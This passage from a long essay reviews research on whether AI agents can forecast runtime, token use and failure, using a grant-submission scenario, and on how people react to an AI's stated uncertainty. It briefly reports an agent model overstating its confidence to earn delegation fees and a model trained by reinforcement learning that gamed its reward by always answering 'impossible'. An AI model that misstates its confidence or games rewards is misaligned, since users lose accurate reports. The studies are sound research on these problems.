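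Information also goes out of date while an agent works. If the agent checked on Monday that the administrator was free and the portal session was active, both may have changed by Thursday. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote conversations in which a user returns after a gap and asks about something the agent looked up earlier. People judged whether the agent should look it up again or answer from what it had. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55% for agreement with these judgments, where guessing scores 50%. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%.

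When given timestamps, most models checked more often overall, even when people thought it unnecessary. A short reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect, and detailed examples helped only a few models, such as OpenAI's o3. Additional training produced large gains in small models. Until agents have such training, the simplest safeguard is a harness that makes them recheck the portal and the administrator's availability before every report. Cheng and colleagues count an unnecessary check as an error, but for the grant it would take a few seconds.

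### How often a run outlasts its forecast

The researcher needs to know how likely the agent is to run past the deadline. The published averages give a rough estimate if we assume the errors are *lognormal*, meaning that the logarithm of forecast divided by runtime follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. Under this assumption, it is natural to measure errors in doublings and halvings.

About one run in five takes more than twice as long as Fable forecast, even though most of its forecasts are too high. This estimate assumes that the logarithm of forecast time divided by actual time follows a normal curve. For Fable, that logarithm averages ln 1.3, or 0.26, and its absolute value averages ln 2.6, or 0.96. A normal curve with those averages has a standard deviation of about 1.17. A run takes more than twice its forecast when the logarithm is below −ln 2, or −0.69, which is (0.69 + 0.26) / 1.17,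 or 0.82, standard deviations below the average. In a normal curve, 21% of values lie below that point.

The same curve implies that 41% of runs take longer than forecast. The actual share was about 37%, so the assumption fits reasonably well near the middle, but it could be badly wrong for very long runs.

The same calculation gives 21% for Astra and 7% for Sol. Sol has the largest typical error of the three but is the least likely to be late, because it tends to overestimate how long tasks will take. Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three to remove this bias would reduce its typical error to a factor of about 2.6, but 28% of runs would then take more than twice their forecast. A correction meant for deadlines should therefore focus on runs that take much longer than forecast rather than on the average run.

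Suppose the university approves the application only at 9:00 on Friday, and an agent with Fable's errors then forecasts three hours. The 17:00 deadline is eight hours away, or 2.7 times the forecast, and the agent has a 14% chance of running past it. If the agent would otherwise succeed 90% of the time, and lateness is independent of failure, p rises from 10% to 23%. The agent has a 41% chance of still working at noon, when the administrator would have to start. If it is, it has a 35% chance of missing the deadline, so the researcher should call the administrator at once.

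Starting at 9:00 on Thursday would cut the chance of a late finish to about 1%, and starting on Monday would make it negligible. These estimates cover only the time the agent spends working, not waiting for people, outages or usage limits, which are more likely to make a job of a few hours take all week. These delays aren't any shorter for shorter tasks. An agent that needs a code from the researcher's phone could be delayed two days on a submission that takes 20 minutes.

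Agents may also reach usage limits, which cap how many tokens a customer can use in a given period, sooner than they predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to forecast how many tokens they would need, and every model's forecasts were too low. The forecasts were only weakly or moderately correlated with actual use (0.39 at best), partly because the same agent can use very different amounts on the same task. Across four runs, the highest token use was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. An agent could therefore overestimate how long a task will take and still run out of tokens before finishing it.

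### Ranges from past runs

A single number such as "about three hours" does not show any of this. Under the lognormal assumption, nine in ten of the runs behind that forecast would take between 20 minutes and almost 16 hours. The researcher needs to know the upper end, because it determines how late the agent can safely start and when to check on it.

Asking the agent for a range is not enough, at least on the evidence from token use. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue et al., 2026) compared ranges that were meant to contain the actual token use 90% of the time. The ranges that agents gave before starting contained it only 52.7% of the time, while ranges from a statistical model trained on records of earlier runs contained it 82.0% of the time. For single-number estimates made before the start, however, the trained model was on average slightly less accurate than the best alternative. Past runs were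 therefore more useful for estimating the uncertainty in a forecast than for reducing it, much as with the students who thought about their past assignments.

For the grant, the most useful record is the time from the researcher's request to the portal's confirmation, because it includes waiting for codes, approvals and servers. The record should also include submissions that never finished. Buehler and colleagues had to exclude four students from the 55.5-day average because those students still hadn't submitted two terms later, so the true delay was even longer.

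Even a short record of past submissions can give a usable upper limit on how long the next one will take. If the next submission is no different in kind from the last 29, it is equally likely to have any rank by duration among the 30, so the chance that it takes longer than all the others is 1 in 30, or 3.3%. That assumption would no longer hold if the portal or model changed.

An agent with such a record and a clock could write: "It is 9:00 on Thursday. Half of the last 29 submissions took less than four hours from request to confirmation, and the longest took 26. Your grants office has to start by noon tomorrow, 27 hours from now." The figures are invented for illustration. A researcher who read this message would know that the application will probably go in that afternoon and that the administrator should stay available until the confirmation arrives.

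## Agents asked during the task whether they can still finish

By Wednesday the grant agent knows things it could not have known on Monday, such as whether the portal accepts its files and how long each form takes. It can then say whether it can still finish with its remaining budget, which is a narrower question than how likely it is to succeed. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, usually with a budget set in tokens. At every turn, the model had to give a range for how much more it would need or declare the task impossible.

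The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, with hidden reasoning turned off or set to low. Newer models, or the same models with more reasoning, may well do better.

### Replaying finished runs

The team first let each agent work through a task without enforcing the budget, and recorded every turn, the tokens it used and the final outcome. It then showed the same model the record of the first turn, with a summary of the tokens used so far, and asked for a forecast. It repeated this with the record up to each later turn, stopping at the second-to-last. Because the whole run had been recorded, the team knew how many more tokens the agent actually used after each of these points.

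Forecasting uses tokens too, so asking an agent during live work would have mixed the tokens used for forecasts with those used for the task. The drawback of replaying is that a forecast can't change the work, whereas a live agent that noticed it was running short might start to economise. "Impossible" means only that this particular run failed or went over budget, and another attempt from the same point might have succeeded.

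The team scored three abilities. The first is *feasibility*, the ability to tell runs that will finish within budget from runs that won't. The second is early detection of failure, which looks only at the "impossible" answers. The team scored both with F1, which combines precision, the share of "impossible" answers that are right, with recall, the share of points in failing runs where the agent should answer "impossible" and does. If an agent answers "impossible" ten times and is right eight times, but should have given that answer at 20 points, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. Its F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.53.

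The third ability is giving a good range when the run does succeed. A range that contains the true remaining cost R scores

1 − (upper end − lower end) / R,

with a minimum of zero. A range that misses R scores zero, and so does "impossible". If the grant agent really has four hours of work left, its answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Contains 4 hours? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 4.5 hours | yes | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 |
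| 3 to 6 hours | yes | 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 |
| 1 to 7 hours | yes | 0, because the range is wider than 4 hours |
| 2 to 3.5 hours | no | 0 |
| Impossible | – | 0 |

This score is sensible for planning costs but not quite right for a deadline. It gives zero to both "1 to 7 hours" and "2 to 3.5 hours", yet a researcher with eight hours left could act on the first, because even the upper end fits, while the second might lead them to let the agent start too late.

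### Three token budgets and a warehouse

Three of the four environments had token budgets:

- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes two boxes to their targets on an 8×8 grid, with 2,500 tokens. It can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
- Search-R1 asks questions that take several searches to answer, with 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench asks the agent to fix reported problems in real software, in up to 160 turns.

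In the fourth, Warehouse, the agent runs a consumer-electronics distributor for about five months, in two-week turns. The demand figures come from a real American company. The agent starts with $500,000 and no stock, orders from factories that take 25 to 45 days, and chooses between sea freight (about 32 days) and air freight (about 6). It must forecast whether it can reach a target amount of cash within limits on weeks, total spending and the warehouse space it occupies over time. Meeting one limit can make another harder to meet, since a larger stock brings in more sales but takes up more warehouse space.

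Warehouse has no natural pass mark, so the team invented targets and limits for each recorded run so that half the runs met them and half didn't. Some unreachable targets were up to twice the cash the run had earned, which should be relatively easy to recognise as hopeless.

### Alarms in the last fifth

The most successful agents weren't reliably the best forecasters. On SWE-bench, Opus solved the most tasks, Gemini judged feasibility best, and GPT-5.2's ranges most often contained the true cost. Across models and environments, success and forecasting skill correlated at only about 0.35, though the paper applies this figure to the ranges in one passage and to feasibility in another. A university that picks the agent with the highest success rate may therefore not get the best warnings.

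When a range missed, it was usually too low in all 20 combinations of model and environment. Weaker models gave more optimistic estimates. Asking again later didn't always help. Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban was 21.9 points higher over all turns than on the first turn alone, but Qwen's on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower.

The most serious problem for a deadline is that the warnings came so late. On runs that failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget.

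Suppose the grant agent raises its alarm after using 80% of its time. Starting at 9:00 on Monday gives it 104 hours until the deadline, so the alarm comes at about 20:00 on Thursday. The administrator could still start by noon on Friday, but under the earlier assumptions, the chance of a rescue, r, has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3. If the alarm means a 90% chance of failure, acting on it saves $4,800 on average, compared with $15,600 for the same warning on Monday.

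A later start makes this worse. The administrator needs five hours, which is the last fifth of 25 hours, so an agent that starts after 16:00 on Thursday would raise its alarm too late for the user to switch.

An agent's remaining token budget can also give no sign that the agent is stuck. Waiting for a sign-in code uses almost no tokens, so on Wednesday night the agent could have most of its budget left and no way into the portal. The question has to be whether it can finish by Friday at 17:00, and what else must happen before then.

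### Too few tokens and too many minutes

These low estimates are compatible with *AgentTime*, in which agents mostly forecast longer runtimes than they needed. The agents made those forecasts in minutes, before starting, and an agent can underestimate both how much it will write and how fast it writes. If it expects to use 20,000 tokens in 15 minutes, but uses 40,000 at 100 tokens a second, it finishes in under seven minutes. It has then forecast half the tokens it used and more than twice the time it needed.

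The models and tasks also differed, so this example shows only that the two results are compatible. A developer should measure each kind of error separately.

### Stopping at the first alarm

Late and incomplete alarms can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the agent answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

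The counts of stopped runs show how many failures never produced an alarm:

| | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs with an alarm | The same, leaving out Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 58% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 55% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 46% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 37% | 16% |

Warehouse also accounts for much of the large token savings from late alarms. GPT-5.2 saved 91% there, 20% on SWE-bench and nothing on Search-R1, where runs were short. The stopping rule also ends a run after a single early "impossible", even if the model would have given a different answer a turn later.

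Outside Warehouse, alarms were rare but nearly always right. Gemini raised one on 65 of 157 failed runs and on at most 2 of 163 successful ones. If the grant agent raised alarms at the same rates, and its overall risk of failure was 27%, as in the computer-use benchmark, its risk would be about 93% after an alarm and 18% without one. Even 18% is more than five times the researcher's threshold. So the researcher should act on an alarm at once, but shouldn't release the administrator just because the agent hasn't raised one.

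### Training a model to say "impossible"

The team also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on an easier version of Sokoban, using 794 examples labelled with the right answers (*supervised fine-tuning*). Its accuracy at judging feasibility rose from 25.5% to about 90% on a test in which half the cases were impossible. The untrained model scored below the 50% it would have got by always giving the same answer, mainly because it recognised only 4.7% of the impossible cases. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and needed to learn how to express it.

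Good ranges were harder to teach. The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on moderately narrow ranges raised this to 37%, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones, raised it to 47%. After reinforcement learning, the midpoint of a typical range was off by 28%. Fine-tuning on very wide ranges produced ranges that contained the true cost more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were off by about 170%, so they were little use for planning.

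Reinforcement learning without the examples failed. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time, and the reward helps explain why. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, so when half the cases were impossible, always giving that answer earned 0.1 on average, compared with 0.021 for the untrained model. A warning system trained this way would send every researcher to the administrator on Monday, whatever the application. Rewards for accurate confidence need to be designed so that a model can't raise its score by always giving the same answer.

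The results also depended heavily on the task. A model trained on Warehouse gave cost ranges that contained the true cost 78.5% of the time, while none of the ranges from a model trained on SWE-bench did. Models tested on a task they hadn't trained on earned only 17% to 36% of their original reward. That comparison is rough, because one task may be harder than another. But the model trained on Search-R1 and tested on Sokoban gave no ranges that contained the true cost. An agent trained on puzzles is therefore unlikely to give good warnings about grant portals.

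### Monitors outside the agent

Later work has tried using a separate monitor instead of the agent's own judgment. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on finished coding runs to predict whether a run would eventually fail, regardless of its cost. After step 5 and every three steps from then on, the monitor reads the agent's three most recent steps and stops the run if the failure score passes a fixed threshold.

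Agents' answers gave some signal as early as step 5, with an AUROC of about 0.64 on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, but the same threshold worked very differently on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped 1% of the runs that would have succeeded and only 5% of those that would have failed. On the longer tasks of SWE-bench Pro, it stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded (40 runs) and 43.5% of those that would have failed (30 runs). A researcher who can accept 29 false alarms for every failure caught would be satisfied with the second result, but the threshold would still miss more than half the failures.

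The best monitor in the study was a large model, Claude Opus 5, reading runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, it caught 32% of failures and stopped 4% of the runs that would have succeeded. Liang and colleagues count it as a loss because its checks cost $127 over 425 runs, or about 30 cents a run, which was more than the computing they saved. For someone with $20,000 at stake, it is worth buying.

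Signs that a run will fail can appear in a model's internal activity before they appear in its behaviour. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this activity to predict failure in three small models playing a crafting game and shopping on a simulated website. In most cases this worked from the first or second round, while signs such as error messages became useful only around the third or fourth. Stopping runs that were predicted to fail, at a setting meant to keep 90% of successful runs, saved 25% to 60% of tokens. Like Mammen and colleagues' classifier, this method needs access to the model's internals, but it can warn of failure before the run ends.

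Ruan and colleagues also point out that false alarms add up. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of good runs at each check would flag about 23% of them at least once over five independent daily checks. Someone who wants to limit the false-alarm rate for a whole week has to set that limit for all five checks together.

### Asking for help while it still helps

An agent that can't tell it will fail may still notice that it lacks something. The most useful warning it can give is then to ask the researcher about it early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for a task and gave it back at a chosen point in the run. In one set of tool-use tasks with unclear goals, agents solved 40% of the tasks at least once in three tries without the missing information. They solved 78% if they got it a tenth of the way through,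 50% at three tenths, and 39% at seven tenths. Supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, helped less but remained useful until about halfway. The samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

In a separate test, the agents could ask for what was missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A grant agent that asks this late might fill in the forms for the wrong funding scheme before asking on Wednesday which scheme the proposal is for.

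Some gaps in the information become apparent only during the work, so asking everything on Monday morning isn't a full solution. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five such gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request, which is another reason for a dry run on Monday. Even with a tool for asking questions, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the database tasks, though every model solved more than 85% when it had all the information from the start.

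The person who can answer may also be busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a theoretical study of agents that compete for one person's attention, notes that an early question lets the person answer while the agent works on other parts of the task. If the researcher is teaching all Thursday, an agent that asks at 9:00 on Wednesday loses very little time, but one that asks a day later could lose the whole day.

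The newest models seem to be better at telling people things in time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated day's work with colleagues played by other models. On average, agents passed 81.7% of the checks on giving the right people the right information at the right time, and the three best set-ups passed 91.1%. Those checks cover all kinds of messages, most of them easier to send than a warning that the agent is about to miss a deadline. Even the best agent completed only half the tasks correctly in all three attempts.

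### A checkpoint fixed on Monday

An agent may fail without warning, so the researcher needs a rule that doesn't depend on one. A *checkpoint* is a time, chosen in advance, by which the agent must have produced a particular result. If the result is missing, the fallback starts, whether the agent has reported a failure, crashed, stopped to wait for a code or overestimated its progress.

For the grant, the checkpoint could be noon on Wednesday, by which time the portal should contain a complete draft with every attachment and no validation errors. The researcher or the harness can check the portal directly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the agent's step count isn't an adequate measure of progress.

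A vague check is not much better. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without telling them what to look for. Four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. Another model, given a list of specific requirements, agreed with human reviewers on 94.7% of runs. Asking "Does the portal show all six attachments?" is therefore a much stronger check than asking "Is the application going well?"

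The checkpoint should come well before noon on Friday, but not so early that runs on track to finish would usually miss it. A record of past submissions would help in choosing the time. If nine in ten successful submissions had a complete draft within a day, the lack of one after two days is a strong warning.

Suppose the researcher has reserved the administrator but relies on the agent's own alarms, and that these come for 41% of failures, as Gemini's did outside Warehouse. Even if every alarm comes early enough and the administrator succeeds 95% of the time when called, r is only about 0.39. At a 27% risk of failure, the expected cost is about $3,900. If a checkpoint reveals 95% of failures in time, r returns to 0.9 and the expected cost falls to $1,140. The checkpoint's 95% detection rate is an assumption. A checkpoint on Wednesday also can't catch an outage on Friday, so the researcher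 would want a second checkpoint on Thursday for the portal's confirmation.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that stops coding runs when they look likely to fail and keeps their edits for the next attempt, because a failed run may contain useful partial progress. If the grant agent misses a checkpoint, it can also stop editing and hand over its draft with a list of what is missing. The administrator might then need two hours instead of five, which would move the last switching time on Friday from noon to 15:00.

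## Whether people heed an AI's stated uncertainty

An alarm or a missed checkpoint saves the grant only if the researcher then calls the administrator. In experiments, people usually rely on an AI less after it expresses doubt. They may trust it less on everything, including the tasks it gets right, or they may become selective and trust it less only where it is wrong.

Suppose 100 researchers each give an agent a submission, and ten of the submissions will fail. If warnings lead a random 30 researchers to reserve an administrator, they will cover about three of the failures and save about $54,000. If the 30 include everyone whose submission will fail, they will save $180,000. The reservations cost $18,000 either way, so they save more than they cost even if the warnings only make researchers trust the agent less in general. If the only help were a consultant at $4,500, 30 random bookings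 would cost $135,000, more than they would save.

### What people infer from an AI's wording

A model's internal probabilities contain information about its errors, but much of that information never reaches the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the judgments of people who read the ordinary explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

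In a second experiment, the team had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. People were more confident when the explanations sounded surer. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, although the extra length made them no better at spotting errors. A long report from the grant agent about everything it did on Tuesday could therefore reassure the researcher without containing any evidence that the submission will go through.

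Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, people's judgments were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, but it comes from filtering existing data, and nobody in the study used an AI that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

### Hedges on right and wrong moves

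*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested both well-placed and badly placed hedges. Its 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place. Participants could accept each move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

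| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. When the researchers hedged the messages about wrong moves, participants became selective and did about as well as people who could see the board. But this required knowing which moves were wrong, information a real agent doesn't have.

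The fourth row is closer to what an agent could do, but its results are much less encouraging. The model hedged on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, based on its own uncertainty. So 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Acceptance of the 13 right moves with hedges fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The figures for those 13 moves are only descriptive, and the overall differences from the group that saw just a description were not statistically significant. If the rise is real, people may take the absence of a hedge as reassurance. A researcher who is used to the agent's warnings might then release the administrator in a week when the agent gives no warning.

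The plain description expressed no doubt, yet it cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged, because participants could compare the piece with the instruction. The grant agent can likewise report, "I chose the early-career category and attached last year's budget form". A researcher who knows that the form has changed will spot the error, even if the agent has detected no error.

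### Hedges that carry no information

Microsoft's design guidance suggests first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to reduce overreliance. In the experiment behind that advice, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw AI answers, half of which were wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges, another saw first-person hedges on half the answers, and the third saw impersonal ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The team chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong.

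| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 64% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | – | 74% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy. The impersonal ones also did both, but not significantly. Random hedges could help because people relied on the AI far too much and had a better alternative. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the no-hedge group got only 33% of the questions right, compared with 65% for people without the AI. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web more often when an answer came with a hedge.

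This was mostly a general loss of trust, but it was still useful. The puzzle participants had no such outside source, which may be why poorly placed hedges helped them little. The grant researcher has a good alternative source in the administrator, so a warning may still be worth giving even if it doesn't identify the failures.

### Making people think before they see the advice

People can easily overlook a stated confidence level. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation, and others also saw a confidence percentage when the AI was uncertain. The remaining AI users had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before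 they saw the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately and 48% of the time if they first had to make their own decision, wait or click to see it. Showing the AI's confidence as a percentage made no significant difference. The delays did not raise accuracy across all the meals, and people still did worse on the AI's errors than those who worked without it. Participants also tended to do worse on these errors when they liked and trusted the system more, so a product team guided by satisfaction ratings may remove the features that protect users.

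For the grant, the agent could ask on Monday, "Who would submit this if I couldn't?" before giving its own estimate. The researcher would then have to think about the administrator before seeing a reassuring 90%.

Confidence levels seemed to help in *Engaging with AI* by Chen, Luo and Sra (2025). They gave 108 people 20 questions on planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then with an AI suggestion, then with one of six aids. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned an initially correct answer in 94 of 203 cases. The 18 people who saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate, but that gain could have come from accepting more good suggestions, rejecting more bad ones, or seeing each question three times.

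### Numbers, words and first-person phrasing

The wording of an AI's stated uncertainty can greatly change whether people rely on its answer, but the effect is hard to control. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on those that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. The rates for two near-synonyms, "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I'm fairly sure it's", were 52% and 68%. That gap may be only four people, since all the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 answers per phrase. Even so, an agent can't rely on "fairly sure" to convey a 10% risk rather than a 30% one.

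A number avoids that problem, but people may not use it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people to judge 15 pictures of skin lesions, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 12 of them. Participants saw either no confidence level, a raw percentage, a percentage corrected to match the AI's past accuracy, or the corrected figure as a frequency. For example, they might read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

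People switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher, but only when that confidence was shown as a frequency. No format stopped them from switching to wrong answers. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 44% of the time with no confidence level, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the corrected percentage and 57% with the frequency. These differences could easily be due to chance, since there were only 86 such cases.

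The two results are compatible, because presenting an AI's confidence better can't make up for confidence that doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. The AI's raw confidence was 94% on one of its three errors and 82% on another, so someone who relied on its confidence would still have made those mistakes.

The same limit applies to the grant agent, but its base rate is still useful. "Of 100 submissions like this one, about ten fail" is easy to picture and gives the researcher a figure to compare with their threshold. The agent can put this in the first person, as in Microsoft's example "I am 60% confident that…", but the medical experiment suggests that this may make people less willing to use it. Willingness to use the system in that experiment was 2.9 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges, 3.3 without hedges and 3.4 with impersonal ones.

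### When people delegate

In most of these experiments, people took advice and then gave their own answer. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied something closer to delegation in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. For each item, they could accept the AI's output or act independently. The AI's accuracy differed between the three tasks, and participants reported how accurate they thought it was.

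People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Within a task, people adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. These beliefs were the main influence on whether people delegated to the AI.

A researcher whose agent has polished proposals well for months may therefore start out overconfident that it can also submit one. Suppose the researcher puts the risk of failure at 1%, and new evidence should raise that to 5%. If they raise their estimate only half as far, to 3%, it stays just below their threshold of 3.3% and they don't reserve the administrator. This example assumes that people respond to a warning as they do to seeing the AI succeed or fail, which the experiment didn't test.

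Users may have good reason to doubt what an agent tells them. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task, even if the agent fails. When a language model was put in the agent's role and told its true chance of success on each task, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. The users were simulated, so the result doesn't show how people would react, but it does suggest why a sensible person might discount "90% likely to succeed" from an agent that is paid per task.

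In this model, a warning is more credible than a promise of success, because the agent loses its fee if the user responds by doing the job themselves. If every dishonest agent claims high confidence, a user who hears a low estimate can conclude that the agent is honest. The grant researcher might reasonably take "I may fail" more seriously than "I will succeed" from the same agent.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

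The main objection to these warnings is that people who receive them often will learn to ignore them. Frequent warnings are hard to avoid because models' confidence only partly separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that this confidence typically has an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions, and gives an example in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. If 25 of 100 submissions were going to fail, warnings that strict would flag about 23 of the failures and at least 38 of the successes. That is fewer than two false alarms for each failure caught. The warnings would be worthwhile for the grant researcher even at 29, but only if the researcher keeps responding to them.

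Some evidence suggests that people heed mild hedges less when an agent often sounds unsure. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two agents. Players saw only the start of each agent's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. One agent mixed moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" with very confident ones, while the other mixed the same moderate phrases with very unsure ones. People relied on the moderate phrases about 5 points more often when they came from the usually unsure agent, seemingly because a mild hedge from that agent was reassuring.

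Players were also less willing to work with the unsure agent again (40%, compared with 74% for the confident one). The study took place in a single sitting with 30 questions per agent, so it can't show what happens over months, but it suggests why a company might want its agent to warn less.

People can also learn to correct for an AI that warns too much. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them the outcome after each of 50 trials. One version of the AI was underconfident and typically stated about 50% confidence when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. People's accuracy with this version rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 88% in the last ten. With an overconfident version, it rose from 55% to 87%. Participants kept paying attention to low confidence levels and learned which levels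 indicated a wrong answer.

However, the conditions for learning were ideal. An ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time, whereas coding agents' forecasts before starting work barely beat guessing. Participants also completed all 50 trials in about nine minutes, but someone submitting two grant applications a year would need 25 years to get the same experience.

With so few cases, the researcher's own experience will often be misleading. An agent that fails one submission in ten will often complete its first five, and each success makes the warning look unnecessary. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy affected whether people accepted its answers more than its stated confidence did. If that holds for agents, five successful submissions will probably influence the researcher more than five warnings that one in ten fails.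 The warning could address this: "My last five submissions for you went through, but 20 of the 200 I have made to this portal failed."

The agent can also warn only when the risk crosses the user's cost-loss threshold. This removes warnings that aren't worth acting on, but this researcher would still get a warning for every submission, because a steady 10% risk always crosses the threshold.

A developer might then warn only about the riskiest submissions. The alarm in the earlier example catches 60% of failures but also goes off on 40% of successes. At a 10% overall risk of failure, it saves the researcher an average of $828 per submission if they always act on it. Warning on every submission saves $1,200 if they always act on the warning, so it is the better choice as long as they act on at least 69% of the warnings. If they get so used to the warnings that they act on fewer than that, the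 selective alarm is better, provided they act on it every time.

It is probably better to separate routine preparation from alarms. Monday's message can present the administrator as a normal part of the plan, like insurance, so that the message doesn't look like a mistake if the submission succeeds. The agent can then save a more urgent message for news that calls for a change of plan, such as a lost login on Wednesday night. That message should offer an action, such as "I can't sign in to the portal. Shall I send your draft to the grants office now?" None of the experiments above compared a bare warning with one that offers an action, but the medical hedges worked best where people could check another source, and replying "yes" takes less effort than working out whom to call.

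### From single answers to a deadline on Friday

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that in most research on trust and reliance, the human makes the decisions and AI assists on tasks the researchers selected. The experiments above mostly fit that description. Participants had an answer or a move in front of them, chose within minutes, and lost at most a few points or cents for a bad choice.

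The grant researcher has nothing to inspect on Monday. Heeding the warning means spending $600 and making a phone call now, while ignoring it has no consequences until Friday. They have also handed the task over and are busy with something else, so they may not read the message at all. And like the thesis students, they may think mostly about their plan for this project, which could make a 10% failure rate seem irrelevant.

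On the other hand, $20,000 is a much better reason to pay attention than a trivia score, and a researcher who has all of Monday to decide may think more carefully than someone judging a puzzle move. It is hard to say which influences would be stronger. Research on automated driving measures how much lead time people need to take over, but that time is in seconds and the person is already in the driver's seat.

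A university could avoid depending on how each researcher reacts by automatically reserving the administrator whenever someone gives an agent a grant submission, and letting the researcher cancel. A researcher who didn't read Monday's message would still have a fallback on Friday, and would have to decide to take the risk in order to save the $600.

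## Takeover requests in automated driving

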